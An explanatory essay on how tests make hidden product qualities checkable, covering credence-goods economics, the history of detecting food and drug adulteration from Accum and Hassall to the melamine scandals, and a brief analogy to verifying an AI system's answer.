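# How tests make hidden qualities checkable, in goods and in AI outputs

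## What makes a quality hidden, and what a test has to supply

Economists sort a product's qualities by when, if ever, a buyer can judge them. A tomato's colour is a search attribute, which a shopper can see before she pays. Its taste is an experience attribute, which she learns by eating it. Whether it was grown organically is a credence attribute, which she has to take on trust because neither looking nor eating reveals it. Since the early nineteenth century, laboratory tests, inspection, certificates and tamper-evident records have made many credence attributes of food, drugs and manufactured goods checkable. The outputs of AI systems pose the same problem. Someone who asks an AI system for a computer program or advice can check some qualities of the result and must trust the rest.

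### Search, experience and credence

The economist Phillip Nelson drew the first distinction in "Information and Consumer Behavior" (1970). In a later paper on advertising, Nelson restated it as the difference between qualities that a consumer can determine by inspecting a brand before purchase, such as the style of a dress, and qualities that she cannot. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, with repair services as a typical example. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, identified two features of credence goods. The customer lacks the expertise to say what service she needs, and it is cheaper to buy the diagnosis and the service from the same person. A garage that does both therefore has an incentive to recommend unnecessary repairs.

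Few products are purely search goods, experience goods or credence goods, though much of this literature classifies them that way. A buyer can see a car's paint in the showroom and learns its fuel consumption over some months of driving, but she may never learn whether the garage changed the part on the bill. It is more accurate to classify attributes, and even an attribute can change class. *Interaction Between Food Attributes in Markets* (Grolleau and Caswell, 2006) gives examples from food. Opaque packaging turns colour from a search attribute into an experience attribute, and a compulsory label turns the use of genetically modified ingredients from a credence attribute into a search attribute. Long supply chains can hide an origin that was once plain to the buyer.

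The class also depends on who is buying. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out that a patient with medical training may be able to judge whether a proposed treatment is necessary. Often a quality can be checked, but only by impractical means. For example, a surgeon could check the quality of a breast implant by taking it out. So a credence attribute is one that the buyer cannot judge, or can judge only by impractical means, even after use.

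Hidden quality damages a market even when most sellers are honest. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) showed that when only sellers can tell good used cars from bad ones, all the cars must sell at one price. Owners of good cars therefore keep them, and average quality falls. In his example, no cars sell at any price, even though some buyers would always pay more for the cars than some owners would accept.

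### What she needed and what she received

The word "credence" covers two kinds of buyer ignorance, and what a test can do depends on the kind. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) describes two nearly separate literatures. In one, the buyer cannot identify the quality that fits her needs, and the standard cases are medicine, repairs and financial advice. In the other, she cannot tell what quality she received except at great expense, and the standard case is organic food.

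Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the everyday advice that if a mechanic says he must replace a part, you should ask him to put the old one in the trunk of your car. The old part is some evidence that he did the replacement. It is also evidence that the replacement was necessary if the customer can recognise the defect in it, but most customers cannot.

An expert can cheat a customer in three ways. He overtreats when he does an expensive job where a cheap one would be enough, undertreats when he does a cheap job that leaves the problem unsolved, and overcharges when he does the cheap job and bills for the expensive one. Which of these a dishonest expert chooses depends on what the customer can check. If she can check only whether her car runs, a dishonest mechanic will do a small repair that fixes it and charge for a large one, since doing the large one would cost him more. If she can also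 see the replaced parts, he can't overcharge, but he will do the large repair, needed or not, if it is more profitable.

When a customer can check which repairs she received, a garage may switch to recommending repairs she doesn't need, which wastes parts and labor. In theory, pricing can fix this, because a mechanic who earns the same whichever repair he does has no reason to recommend the wrong one. Kerschbamer and Sutter add that the check itself can fail, since a garage might show the customer worn parts from somebody else's car.

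Kerschbamer and Sutter, with colleagues, studied both kinds of ignorance in an experiment with taxis in Athens. Undercover passengers took 348 rides in groups of three, leaving for the same destination at almost the same time. One posed as a local, one as a Greek from out of town and one as a foreigner, and each carried a GPS logger. To measure overcharging, the researchers needed only the logged route and the official tariff. Drivers overcharged foreigners on 23% of rides and Greek passengers on 6%. Detours were harder to measure because a single ride doesn't show how short the route could have been, so the researchers compared each ride with the shortest of its three. Drivers took both foreigners and out-of-town Greeks on longer routes than locals. The researchers could tell what a passenger received from the GPS log, but to tell what she needed they had to compare three nearly simultaneous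 rides, which an ordinary passenger can't arrange.

Outside experiments, evidence about whether a service was needed tends to be statistical. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was one third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were. This suggests that patients who know more accept fewer operations, though doctors may also differ from other people in their health or their willingness to have surgery. A patient cannot use the study to determine whether her own operation was necessary.

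A test usually helps with the second kind of ignorance. An assay, a procedure that measures the presence or amount of something in a sample, can show that milk contains added water, but not whether the child should be drinking milk. The closest thing to a test of need is a second diagnosis from someone who does not profit from the treatment. Separating doctors from pharmacies follows the same logic.

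Economists disagree on how far competition alone could keep experts honest about what customers need. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, competition is enough if customers are alike, going elsewhere after a diagnosis isn't worthwhile, and the customer can either verify the treatment or hold the expert liable for a bad one. Chiu and Karni drop the first two conditions. In their model, customers differ in how burdensome they find a second opinion and in how patient they are, the two suppliers have queues of different lengths, and no equilibrium is free of fraud. Real customers differ in these ways, so Chiu and Karni's model is the more plausible guide to a garage or a clinic.

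### The four parts of a conversion

From here on, "conversion" means making a credence attribute checkable, either before or after use. For food, the best-known account is a 1996 paper by Caswell and Mojduszka. Grolleau and Caswell summarise its argument as being that labelling can turn an experience or credence attribute into a search attribute. In *How Labeling of Safety and Process Attributes Affects Markets for Food*, Caswell explains that labelling needs standards for which attributes firms must or may declare and what form the claims take, as well as certification or enforcement to make firms comply. In one of her examples, a government also makes meat producers test for bacteria and print the level on the pack.

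Such a rule has four components: a quality scale, a required test, a reporting format, and enforcement that keeps the reports truthful. Any one of them can be missing while the others are in place.

A test for a quality like "fresh" first needs a scale that defines what the word means. In the early 1990s, several American companies sold pasta sauces and orange juice as "fresh" after heating them. The Food and Drug Administration successfully challenged the labels, and each case settled part of what counts as fresh.

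The test then has to place an item on the scale, and the practical question is often where and when to measure. Caswell notes that bacteria levels in food can change after it leaves the plant, so a reading that was accurate there may be wrong by the time the food reaches the shop. Sometimes measuring the quality costs too much, and the tester uses a proxy test, which measures something correlated with it. In Grolleau and Caswell's example, showing that a food has no pesticide residue may be too expensive, so inspectors check the farm's practices instead. The shopper then relies on the organic label as evidence of those practices, which are a proxy for the absence of residue.

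The format of a test result determines whether people can use it. Grolleau and Caswell cite work on environmental report cards, which summarise a product's environmental performance graphically but give no verdict. The cards were useless to consumers who lacked the time or expertise to read them. A required format also limits selective disclosure. Companies have a market reason to declare good attributes but not bad ones, so a nutrition rule may require a firm that advertises high fibre to state the fat and cholesterol as well.

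Enforcement matters most for credence attributes, because a buyer who cannot detect the quality cannot detect a false label about it either. Without enforcement, a label is just another claim by the seller. Enforcement was partial for egg safety in 1996, when Michael Foods began test-marketing in-shell pasteurized eggs in Minnesota. The suggested price was $1.39 a dozen, against an average of about 85 cents for ordinary large eggs. The government prohibited deceptive claims and reviewed particular ones case by case, but had no formal programme for egg safety claims. Some competitors sought certification from the Department of Agriculture, presumably because shoppers had little other reason to believe the extra 54 cents bought safer eggs.

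### Checkable before use, or only after

A test with all four parts usually turns a hidden quality into a search attribute, which the buyer can check before deciding. Other tools reveal the quality only later. The GPS log, for example, shows an overcharge once the ride is over. The quality is then an experience attribute, and the seller's wish to sell again protects the buyer instead.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when that wish is strong enough. They assume no courts and no honesty, only firms that maximise wealth. Buyers cannot tell high quality before purchase, but they discover it in use and tell one another at no cost, so a firm that cheats once loses all its future sales at the higher price. Let *H* be the honest firm's profit per period beyond its costs, *C* the larger profit it makes in the one period when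 it sells poor goods at the good price, and *r* the interest rate per period. Honesty is worth *H/r* and cheating is worth *C/(1 + r)*, so the firm stays honest when

*C/H < (1 + r)/r*.

At an interest rate of 5% the right-hand side is 21, so a firm will keep its promises unless one round of cheating earns more than 21 times the profit of an honest period. Under perfect competition *H* is zero, so cheating is always profitable. Buyers therefore have to pay a premium over cost so that the seller has something to lose by cheating.

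This argument depends on buyers discovering the poor quality. Suppose they notice it each period only with probability *d*, and the firm cheats until they do. (This extension is simple arithmetic and not part of the original model, though Klein and Leffler remark that imperfect communication among buyers raises the necessary premium.) Cheating is then worth *C/(r + d)*, and the condition becomes *C/H < (r + d)/r*. With certain discovery the limit is 21, as before. With a one-in-ten chance it falls to 3, and with one in a hundred to 1.2. For a pure credence attribute, *d* is zero and the limit is 1, which *C/H* always exceeds because poor goods cost less to make. No premium helps, because a higher price also raises the profit from cheating.

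So repeat purchase disciplines sellers of experience attributes but not sellers of credence attributes. It is hardly needed for search attributes, because the buyer can turn down a bad item on the spot, even from a seller she will never meet again. When quality shows only after purchase, other conditions must also hold. Buyers must know which firm made the item, because otherwise, as Klein and Leffler note, the loss from one firm's bad goods falls on the whole industry. A cheat must also be unable to come back under a new name. A later paper, *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, objects that the model relies on consumers knowing firms' costs, since otherwise they cannot tell whether a price includes a large enough premium to keep the seller honest.

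### What a pass is worth

Tests make two kinds of mistakes. A false pass is a bad item that the test accepts, and a false fail is a good item that it rejects. The rates of both mistakes can be measured with samples whose true value is already known. But even a buyer who knows both rates exactly can't tell from them alone how likely an item that passes is to be good.

Suppose a test passes 95% of pure goods and 10% of adulterated ones. If 500 of 1,000 items are adulterated, 475 pure items and 50 adulterated ones pass, so about 90% of the items that pass are pure. If 900 of the 1,000 are adulterated, 95 pure items and 90 adulterated ones pass, so only about 51% of the items that pass are pure, even though the test is the same.

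| Share of goods adulterated | Share of passed goods that are pure | Share of failed goods that are pure |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 98.8% | 33.3% |
| Half | 90.5% | 5.3% |
| Nine in ten | 51.4% | 0.6% |

Before the test, the odds that an item is pure are the ratio of pure items to adulterated ones. A pass multiplies those odds by 95/10, or 9.5, whatever the mix of goods in the market. Odds of 1 to 1 become 9.5 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 9.5 to 9. The last column shows that rejections are less reliable in clean markets. Where only one item in ten is adulterated, a third of the rejected goods are pure.

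In the bad market, reducing false passes would help much more than reducing false failures. Cutting false passes from 10% to 1% would raise the share of passing items that are pure from 51% to 91%, while a test that never failed a pure item would raise it only to 53%.

Free retakes make a pass uninformative. If a seller may submit fresh samples until one passes, and the errors are independent between attempts, every seller eventually passes. The honest seller needs 1.05 attempts on average and the adulterator needs 10, so if each attempt costs money, the seal costs the adulterator 9.5 times as much. That sort of gap keeps a seal informative.

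### One AI answer, sorted

Suppose the manager of a small clinic asks an AI system how to reduce missed appointments. The answer recommends texting patients two days ahead, cites two published studies, and includes a short script that sends the messages.

Whether the two studies exist is a search attribute, because she can look them up in a few minutes before she acts. She has to read them to check whether they support the recommendation, which is a separate attribute and takes more work.

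Whether the script runs is an experience attribute if she installs it and waits for Monday. It becomes a search attribute if she first tries the script on a few invented patients, as a programmer normally would. But a script that runs can still be wrong. If it silently skips patients with foreign phone numbers, she may not notice for a year.

Whether the advice was the best available is a credence attribute of the kind that concerns need. If missed appointments fall from 12% to 9%, she can see the improvement, but not what a phone call, or a message on the morning of the appointment, would have done for the same patients in the same weeks. Similarly, a driver whose car starts again after a repair still doesn't know whether a cheaper repair would have worked.

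## Chemical and microscopic tests for adulterated food and drugs, 1820–1938

Laboratories first made hidden qualities checkable by testing composition, such as whether a wine contained lead or a packet of coffee contained only coffee. Some wine merchants used lead compounds to clear or sweeten sour wine, and picklers cooked vegetables with copper to keep them green. Few buyers could taste either metal in small amounts. In 1820 Friedrich Accum, a German chemist working in London, published *A Treatise on Adulterations of Food, and Culinary Poisons*, with instructions for detecting both metals.

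### Reagent tests

In Accum's test for copper in pickles, the tester chopped the pickles, poured diluted ammonia over them in a stoppered bottle and shook the bottle. Ammonia forms a deep blue compound with dissolved copper, so a blue liquid indicated that the pickles contained copper.

To test wine for lead, Accum saturated water with hydrogen sulphide gas and added a little hydrochloric acid. If the wine contained lead, mixing one part of this reagent with two parts of wine produced a dark precipitate of lead sulphide. Iron also forms a dark sulphide, but the acid keeps it dissolved, so harmless iron did not make a good wine fail the test.

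These tests work because lead and copper react visibly and hardly occur in the pure food. A reagent is much less useful when the food naturally contains the suspected additive. The London physician Arthur Hill Hassall described such a case in *Food Adulterations* (1855). The chemist Andrew Ure had recommended a copper solution for detecting cheap starch sugar (glucose) that grocers mixed into cane sugar. Hassall tried it on 36 sugars from grocers, and all 36 gave the red precipitate that was supposed to prove fraud. Because the results were so uniform, he became suspicious and tested sugar straight from the hogshead, then sugar from the cane itself, and got the same result. The glucose was there naturally, so the test could not show whether a grocer had added any.

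Accum's tests changed little. In *Arthur Hill Hassall*, a memoir by a fellow analyst, Clayton (1908) found that neither Accum's book nor the works that followed over the next thirty years had any practical result. Hassall thought adulteration had increased after Accum's exposure, because dishonest traders learned from it. He gave no counts from before and after, so this is little more than a guess.

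Exposure alone didn't help, because a reader who tested one jar of pickles learned nothing about the jars in the next shop, and for most foods no official had the job of buying samples. Even a ban did little without such an official. The law already fined bakers up to £20 for putting alum in bread, but Hassall found alum in all 24 loaves he bought from London bakers. He also found it in all four loaves he then bought from the League Bread Company, which advertised its bread as free from alum and printed certificates from two chemists. Convictions seem to have had more effect. More than half of the peppers Hassall bought before a round of convictions contained cheap additions such as flour or ground rice. The share was much smaller, though still considerable, among those he bought afterwards.

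### Whether coffee contained chicory

Roasted and ground chicory root looks much like ground coffee. Hassall estimated that a grocer who sold it as coffee made three times the profit. The Treasury lost import duty when chicory replaced coffee, yet a Treasury minute of 1840 had allowed grocers to mix the two.

On 23 May 1850 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir Charles Wood, told the House of Commons that "neither by chemical nor by any other mode" could anyone be certain whether a coffee mixture contained chicory. He relied on three of the leading chemists of the day. If he was right, nobody could have enforced a ban on mixing. The chemists' pessimism was understandable, since roasted chicory, grain and beans all give a brown liquor, and burnt sugar can imitate any of them.

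Hassall used a microscope instead. Roasting chars plant tissue but leaves its structure recognisable, and coffee, a seed, is built differently from chicory, a root. Under 140 times magnification, the coffee bean shows angular cells that stick together so firmly that they break into pieces instead of separating. Its outer membrane has long cells with slanting marks. Chicory root has rounded or elongated cells that separate easily, and bundles of tubes with dotted walls run along its length. A few small vessels lie in the groove of a coffee bean, but each has a single continuous spiral thread, and Hassall thought nobody could confuse them with chicory's. Ure and others had already used the microscope to identify some starches, but according to Clayton nobody had applied it to food systematically.

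He presented his findings to the Botanical Society of London on 2 August 1850, ten weeks after the Chancellor's statement. Thomas Wakley, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, then commissioned him to test food from shops across London, and took on the expense and legal risk. The first report appeared in January 1851.

| Coffees that Hassall tested | Samples | Samples with chicory |
|---|---|---|
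| First series, January 1851 | 34 | 31 |
| Second series, in the same report | 20 | 18 |
| Second report, April 1851 | 42 | 31 |
| Coffee in canisters, bottles and packages | 29 | 28 |
| Fourth report | 20 | 19 |
| After a rule allowing labelled mixtures | 34 | 31 |
| The same 34 shops a few days later | 34 | 25 |

(The sample-by-sample list for the first series shows only roasted corn in one of the 31, so the correct count there may be 30.) Paying more did not help the buyer much. In the first series, three of the ten most expensive coffees were pure, and none of the 24 cheaper ones was.

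Wakley believed that exposure would do no good unless the reports named the sellers, including the honest ones. The January report gave sellers three months' warning and named only the two shops that had sold pure coffee. From April the reports gave the seller's name and address for each sample, so customers could learn which grocers had sold adulterated goods.

Because he named sellers, Hassall examined each article at least twice before publishing anything damaging. One grocer he named, J. A. Abbiss of Gracechurch Street, admitted using chicory but denied that his coffee contained roasted wheat, and four of his employees and his coffee roaster wrote in to support him. Hassall analysed the samples again and still found wheat. He accepted that Abbiss had not known about the wheat and, with no official laboratory to settle the matter, offered him part of the sample to take to other microscopists.

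The government carried out its own check in 1852. That May, John Wood, chairman of the Board of Inland Revenue, wrote to the botanist John Lindley asking for help (the Royal Horticultural Society holds the letter). The resulting *Two reports on the adulteration of coffee* (1852), by Lindley and Hooker, confirmed that the microscope could detect adulterants. The first report found "no difficulty in detecting their mixture however finely they may be ground", as quoted in *International Coffee Day*, a blog post by LGC, the successor to the government's laboratory. The second, in November, extended the method to other substances, including turnips, parsnips, carrots, beans, acorns and malt. Wood's correspondence on coffee and chicory also includes a chemical report on 24 such substances from that December.

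### How much chicory

Finding chicory was easier than measuring it. Pure coffee contains no dotted tubes, so a few fragments with them are enough to show that somebody added a root. To estimate the amount, the analyst had to infer the weight of chicory in a whole packet from a pinch of powder on a slide, where the fragments differed in size and density. Hassall also tried sprinkling the powder on cold water, since oily coffee tends to float and chicory to sink. But some coffee sank and some chicory floated, so he could give only rough fractions such as a third or a half.

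In 1881, Rimmington wrote in the *Pharmaceutical Journal* that the methods for estimating the degree of adulteration were still far from satisfactory. He suggested treating the coffee powder with a weak bleach, which turns chicory almost white in two or three hours and barely affects coffee. The chicory then settles as a pale layer above the dark coffee. This made the chicory easier to identify but did not measure how much there was.

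The better methods compared a sample with the average coffee. Spencer, in *Coffee Adulterants And Their Detection*, a bulletin of the US Department of Agriculture's chemists, recommended the microscope as the surest way to identify chicory. For the amount, Spencer gave a method by the English analyst A. H. Allen. The tester boils the sample in water, filters it, makes the liquid up to ten cubic centimetres per gram of powder, and measures its density *d*. Pure coffee gave 1.0085 on average and pure chicory 1.023. If a mixture falls between them in proportion, then

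*percentage of coffee = 100 × (1.023 − d) / 0.0145*.

By the formula, a density of 1.013 means about 69% coffee, but pure coffees vary in density. If one gave 1.0095 instead of 1.0085, the formula would give 7% chicory where there was none. Any added grain invalidates the calculation, and Spencer concluded that an analyst could state only an approximate percentage.

The amount of chicory mattered because the law had come to permit grocers to sell it mixed with coffee, provided the packet was labelled as a mixture. The fine for selling an unlabelled mixture was £100. Hassall asked for coffee at 34 shops. Of the 31 packets that contained chicory, ten had no label. When he went back a few days later, only two of the 25 mixtures lacked one, an improvement he credited to his own report. But the other 23 shops had sold a labelled mixture to a customer who specifically asked for coffee. The label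 also did not show how much chicory a packet contained. In the first round, six of the mixtures were about a third chicory, 22 were about half, and three were almost all chicory.

### Public analysts and the referee laboratory

Parliament set up an inquiry into adulteration, and in 1860 passed the first general Act against it in Britain. The Act let local authorities appoint public analysts, chemists who would test a buyer's purchase for a fee, but did not require them to, and few did. An Act of 1872 extended the system to drugs and had local officers buy samples, so testing no longer depended on suspicious customers. Candidates for analyst posts eventually had to show that they could use a microscope, which Clayton attributed to Hassall's influence.

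The more durable Sale of Food and Drugs Act of 1875 made it an offence to sell food that was "not of the nature, substance, and quality" that the buyer had demanded, so the prosecution didn't need to show that anyone had been poisoned. An officer taking a sample told the seller that he meant to have it analysed and offered to divide it into three sealed parts, one for the seller, one for the public analyst, and one for the officer to keep. If the two sides disagreed, the magistrates could send the officer's part to the Inland Revenue's chemists at Somerset House in London, who served as a referee that Abbiss and Hassall had lacked.

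Many of the disputes concerned milk. An analyst can measure the solids in milk other than fat, but to infer that someone added water he must also know how much the milk contained when it left the cow. The Society of Public Analysts, founded in 1874, took 9% as the minimum for genuine milk. Somerset House accepted milk below that figure, since some honest cows gave it. Suppose that a sample contained 8.5%. By the analysts' minimum the milk was at least 5.6% added water, while a referee who allowed 8.5% would call it genuine. The two laboratories could agree exactly about the reading and still disagree about the farmer. The referee had a second problem, which was that his portion had often gone sour in its bottle, and he had to make an allowance for the solids it had lost. (Laboratories can also disagree about the reading itself, even when their samples are identical.)

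Analysts' figures could look more exact than these methods justified. In his annual report to March 1894, the public analyst J. Kear Colwell found chicory in three of 20 coffees, at 25%, 30% and 32%. If he used a density method like Allen's, ordinary differences between coffees could have shifted each figure by several points. A shift that small could not have made pure coffee look like any of the three. Three in 20 is also far below the share Hassall found in the 1850s, but one analyst's 20 samples cannot show how much of that fall was due to the law.

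### Paying for milk by its fat

An assay has uses besides convicting sellers. In the United States, cheese factories and creameries commonly paid farmers by the weight of their milk, which rewarded a farmer for watering it or skimming off the cream. Laboratory tests for fat were too slow and expensive to use on each farmer's delivery. In 1890 Stephen Babcock, a chemist at the University of Wisconsin, published a test for fat that a factory worker could do.

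The worker measures 17.6 millilitres of milk into a bottle with a long, graduated neck and adds about the same volume of strong sulphuric acid. The acid dissolves the proteins that keep the fat dispersed in droplets, and the heat of mixing melts the fat. He spins the bottle in a centrifuge, adds hot water to lift the fat into the neck, spins it again and reads the length of the column of fat. The milk weighs about 18 grams, so each 1% of fat is 0.18 grams, which takes up 0.2 millilitres when warm. The marks on the neck are spaced to match, so the worker can read the percentage directly.

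Suppose a farmer adds 25 pounds of water to 100 pounds of milk with 4% fat. He earns a quarter more if the factory pays by weight, but nothing extra if it pays by fat, because 125 pounds at 3.2% contain the same four pounds of fat. Under payment by fat, he also loses money if he skims the milk. The factory no longer has to decide whether thin milk came from a dishonest farmer or a cow that gives poor milk, the question that divided the English analysts, because the price is the same either way.

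The test measured only fat, so milk that was dirty or came from a sick cow could still earn the top price. Farmers also now had to trust the factory to read the bottle correctly, even though it gained from a low reading.

### Food labels and patent medicines in the United States

Advances in chemistry helped sellers adulterate food and helped experts detect it. In an article on the history of American food and drug regulation, the economist Marc Law explains that preservatives could hide decay and that cheap glucose could replace much of the sugar in expensive syrups. Ordinary buyers couldn't detect these changes themselves, and they increasingly bought food from distant strangers. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2004) describes a 1902 Senate report that collected two decades of chemists' studies. The chemists had found watered milk, butter mixed with oleomargarine,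 lard mixed with cottonseed oil, and canned goods with undeclared glucose and preservatives. They could show that food contained a preservative such as borax, but the physicians and scientists who testified to Congress disagreed about whether eating it was harmful.

Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act in 1906, after journalists' reports on meat packing and patent medicines alarmed the public. It banned interstate trade in adulterated and misbranded food and drugs, and required labels to declare mixtures. Drugs listed in either of two reference books, the *United States Pharmacopoeia* and the *National Formulary*, had to meet the standards printed there. Law and Libecap found that the act's supporters included producers who wanted an advantage over rivals, reformers who wanted protection for buyers, and officials who wanted a larger agency, and that none of them got quite what they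 expected.

The enforcing agency was the Bureau of Chemistry, which later became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It was most successful where it could offer producers a benefit. In Law's account, its investigators helped manufacturers make canned goods, poultry products and food colourings more reliable. From 1934, canners of Gulf coast shrimp who packed under FDA supervision could say so on the label. Honest canners gain from such a label, which gives them a reason to let inspectors in. Law's evidence is a set of cases, not a measured comparison of supervised and unsupervised goods.

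Patent medicines were branded remedies sold without a prescription, and many sellers claimed that they cured serious diseases. A maker whose medicine did nothing, however, had no use for the agency's help. In *U.S. v. Johnson* (1911), a case about a product whose labels promised to cure cancer, a majority of the Supreme Court held that the Act's ban on misbranding covered false statements about what a medicine was, such as its ingredients or strength, but not about what it would do. Justice Holmes doubted that Congress had meant to set standards "in regions where opinions are far apart".

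He had a point about the evidence available in 1911. If a label listed a certain amount of quinine, any competent chemist could check it. If a label claimed that the medicine cured cancer, the government could call doctors to deny it, and the seller could call doctors and grateful customers to support it, but there was no agreed procedure for deciding who was right. In 1912 Congress responded with the Sherley Amendment, which banned false and fraudulent claims of cure but required the government to prove that the seller intended to deceive. A seller who believed in his own medicine, or could persuade a jury that he did, was safe. Law concludes that the industry largely escaped control until 1938.

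The law changed after a disaster in 1937, when the Massengill company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical related to antifreeze, and the company had checked the flavour, appearance and smell but not the safety. More than 100 people died. The sulfanilamide was genuine, and selling a dangerous medicine was not in itself illegal, so inspectors seized the stock because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not.

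The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 began requiring companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, though they did not yet have to show that it worked. The act also let the agency take action against false claims of cure on labels without proving intent. The Federal Trade Commission continued to regulate advertising.

### Testing whether a drug works

A cure is hard to check because sick people often recover, or at least survive for a while, without treatment. In 1948 the British Medical Research Council published a trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis of the lungs. Researchers randomly assigned 55 patients to the drug and bed rest, and 52 to bed rest alone. After six months, four patients given the drug had died, compared with 14 given only bed rest. The drug clearly helped, but 38 of the 52 patients who didn't get it were also alive. If they had taken a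 worthless tonic, they could have sincerely said it saved their lives.

Chance assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a large difference in outcome is probably due to the drug. If neither patients nor doctors know who received the drug, their hopes can't affect the results. The researchers then calculate the chance of seeing a difference as large as theirs if the drug had no effect. For deaths in the streptomycin trial, that chance was less than one in a hundred.

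American law required this kind of evidence from 1962. As in 1938, a disaster prompted the change. Thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness, had caused birth defects in thousands of babies in Europe. Although the disaster concerned safety, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments also made companies show that a new drug was effective, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The FDA generally took the plural to mean at least two trials.

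In the ideal case, a drug that does nothing has, by the usual convention, a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial in one trial, so it would pass a rule requiring two independent successes about once in 1,600 attempts. If each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a useful drug, both will succeed only 64% of the time, so the rule rejects about a third of useful drugs unless the company tries again. Repeated attempts let some of these drugs pass, but they also give worthless ones more chances, particularly if the company can leave its failures out of the application.

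The new standard also applied to drugs that had reached the market since 1938. The FDA spent more than twenty years reviewing them and judged roughly 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. The makers had already shown that these products were safe, and an assay could have confirmed what each tablet contained.

Economists still argue about how much harm the requirement did. According to Law, Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and left the public worse off. Peter Temin replied that much of the decline had begun before 1962. Law reads the later research as supporting Peltzman on the narrower point that approval before sale has reduced the supply of new medicines. Some of that reduction came from companies no longer trying to sell ineffective products.

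## Adulterants designed to pass the test: melamine in milk, syrup in honey

Babcock's test separated the fat in a farmer's milk and measured it directly. Protein is harder to separate, so the standard test for it measures nitrogen, which protein contains and fat and sugar do not. In 2008 it emerged that suppliers in China had been watering milk and adding melamine, a nitrogen-rich chemical used to make plastics. The suppliers chose melamine because its nitrogen let the watered milk pass the test, whereas Hassall's grocers had chosen chicory because it looked like coffee.

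### From nitrogen to protein

The method is named after the Danish chemist Johan Kjeldahl, who published it in 1883. For milk, laboratories can follow an ISO standard, *Milk and milk products* (2014). The analyst boils the sample in concentrated sulphuric acid with a copper catalyst, which breaks up the protein and turns its nitrogen into ammonium sulphate. Sodium hydroxide then releases the nitrogen as ammonia. The analyst uses steam to drive the ammonia into boric acid, then measures how much hydrochloric acid is needed to neutralise the ammonia.

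The test measures nitrogen, and the analyst multiplies the result by a fixed factor to get protein. Proteins are about 16% nitrogen on average, so the general factor is 1/0.16, or 6.25. *Methods of Food Analysis*, a chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), lists more specific factors, including 6.38 for milk and 5.70 for the starchy part of wheat. The calculation assumes that nearly all the nitrogen came from protein. According to a note in the ISO standard, the result will be inaccurate if the product contains nitrogen that did not come from milk.

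Melamine is two thirds nitrogen by weight, so one gram reads as 0.667 × 6.38, or about 4.25 grams of protein, although it contains none. Suppose a supplier adds 250 grams of water to a kilogram of milk with 3.2% protein, which lowers the protein to 2.56%. To bring the reading back to 3.2%, he needs another 8 grams of apparent protein, which less than 2 grams of melamine will supply.

### Pet food in 2007, infant formula in 2008

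The first large case in the United States involved wheat gluten, the protein part of wheat, which pet food makers use to thicken gravy. According to the US Department of Justice's *Business Owners Plead Guilty to Distributing Tainted Ingredient Used in Pet Food* (2009), ChemNutra imported more than 800 tonnes of supposed gluten from China between November 2006 and February 2007. The label promised at least 75% protein. The powder was wheat flour with melamine, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *Judge sentences importers of melamine-contaminated ingredients* (2010).

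Manufacturers recalled more than 150 brands. Nobody kept a national count of the animals killed, but owners' reports to the FDA suggest that about 1,950 cats and 2,200 dogs died. ChemNutra's two owners pleaded guilty, and a judge gave each three years' probation and a $5,000 fine.

*Preventing the Adulteration of Food Protein*, an IFT article by three US Pharmacopeia scientists, cites an estimate that a seller would need 10% melamine to halve the cost of gluten. A simple calculation supports this. In 100 grams of such a mixture, 50 grams of gluten at 75% protein supply 37.5 grams of protein, and a nitrogen test using wheat's conversion factor counts the 10 grams of melamine as another 38. The mixture meets the 75% standard even if the other 40 grams contain no nitrogen.

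By late 2007 the trick was widely known, but the food industry did not conclude that other high-protein ingredients were equally exposed. There were older warnings too. In 1959 a chemist had described urea, another cheap source of nitrogen, in animal feed. People worried less about it over time, and in 1988 urea turned up in American wheat.

The milk case came to light because babies fell ill. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009), a paper by World Health Organization (WHO) staff, describes how workers at milk-collecting stations had added melamine to diluted raw milk. Parents began complaining to Sanlu, the company with the worst contamination, in December 2007. Sanlu found melamine in its products in June 2008 but did not tell the local government until August, and the provincial government did not learn of it until 9 September.

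| Date in 2008 | Children affected, by official count | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | 432 cases | 1 |
| 22 September | Nearly 40,000 had sought treatment | 3 |
| 1 December | 294,000 cases, 51,900 of them admitted to hospital at some point | 6 |

(The middle row comes from WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2008) and the others from Gossner and colleagues.) The counts rose partly because China screened 22.4 million children. They may still be too low, since many children with kidney stones had no symptoms. Investigators also tested 40 Sanlu powders from children's homes and found melamine in 93% of them, at a median of 1,900 milligrams per kilogram. That amount adds only about 0.8 percentage points to the protein reading, yet it gave infants at least 40 times the daily dose that WHO's experts considered tolerable. The Taipei Times (2008) reported that the authorities had certified the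 formula as safe.

### Protein tests after melamine

Governments responded first by testing for melamine itself. Most set a limit of 1 milligram per kilogram for infant food and 2.5 for other food, but some treated any trace as a violation. Traces are common, because melamine gets into food from packaging and pesticides. Canadian officials found melamine in 60 of 80 ordinary infant formulas, at no more than 0.35 milligrams per kilogram. All 80 would have passed the 1 milligram limit, but a zero-tolerance rule would have failed the 60 with traces.

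A melamine test won't detect other chemicals added to raise the protein reading, so chemists also looked for ways to exclude nitrogen that doesn't come from protein. The dairy industry already had one. The analyst adds an acid that makes the protein clump together, separates it from the liquid, and runs the Kjeldahl test on the protein alone. Prepared Foods, a trade magazine, reported that laboratories seldom took this extra step because it was slow and hard to automate.

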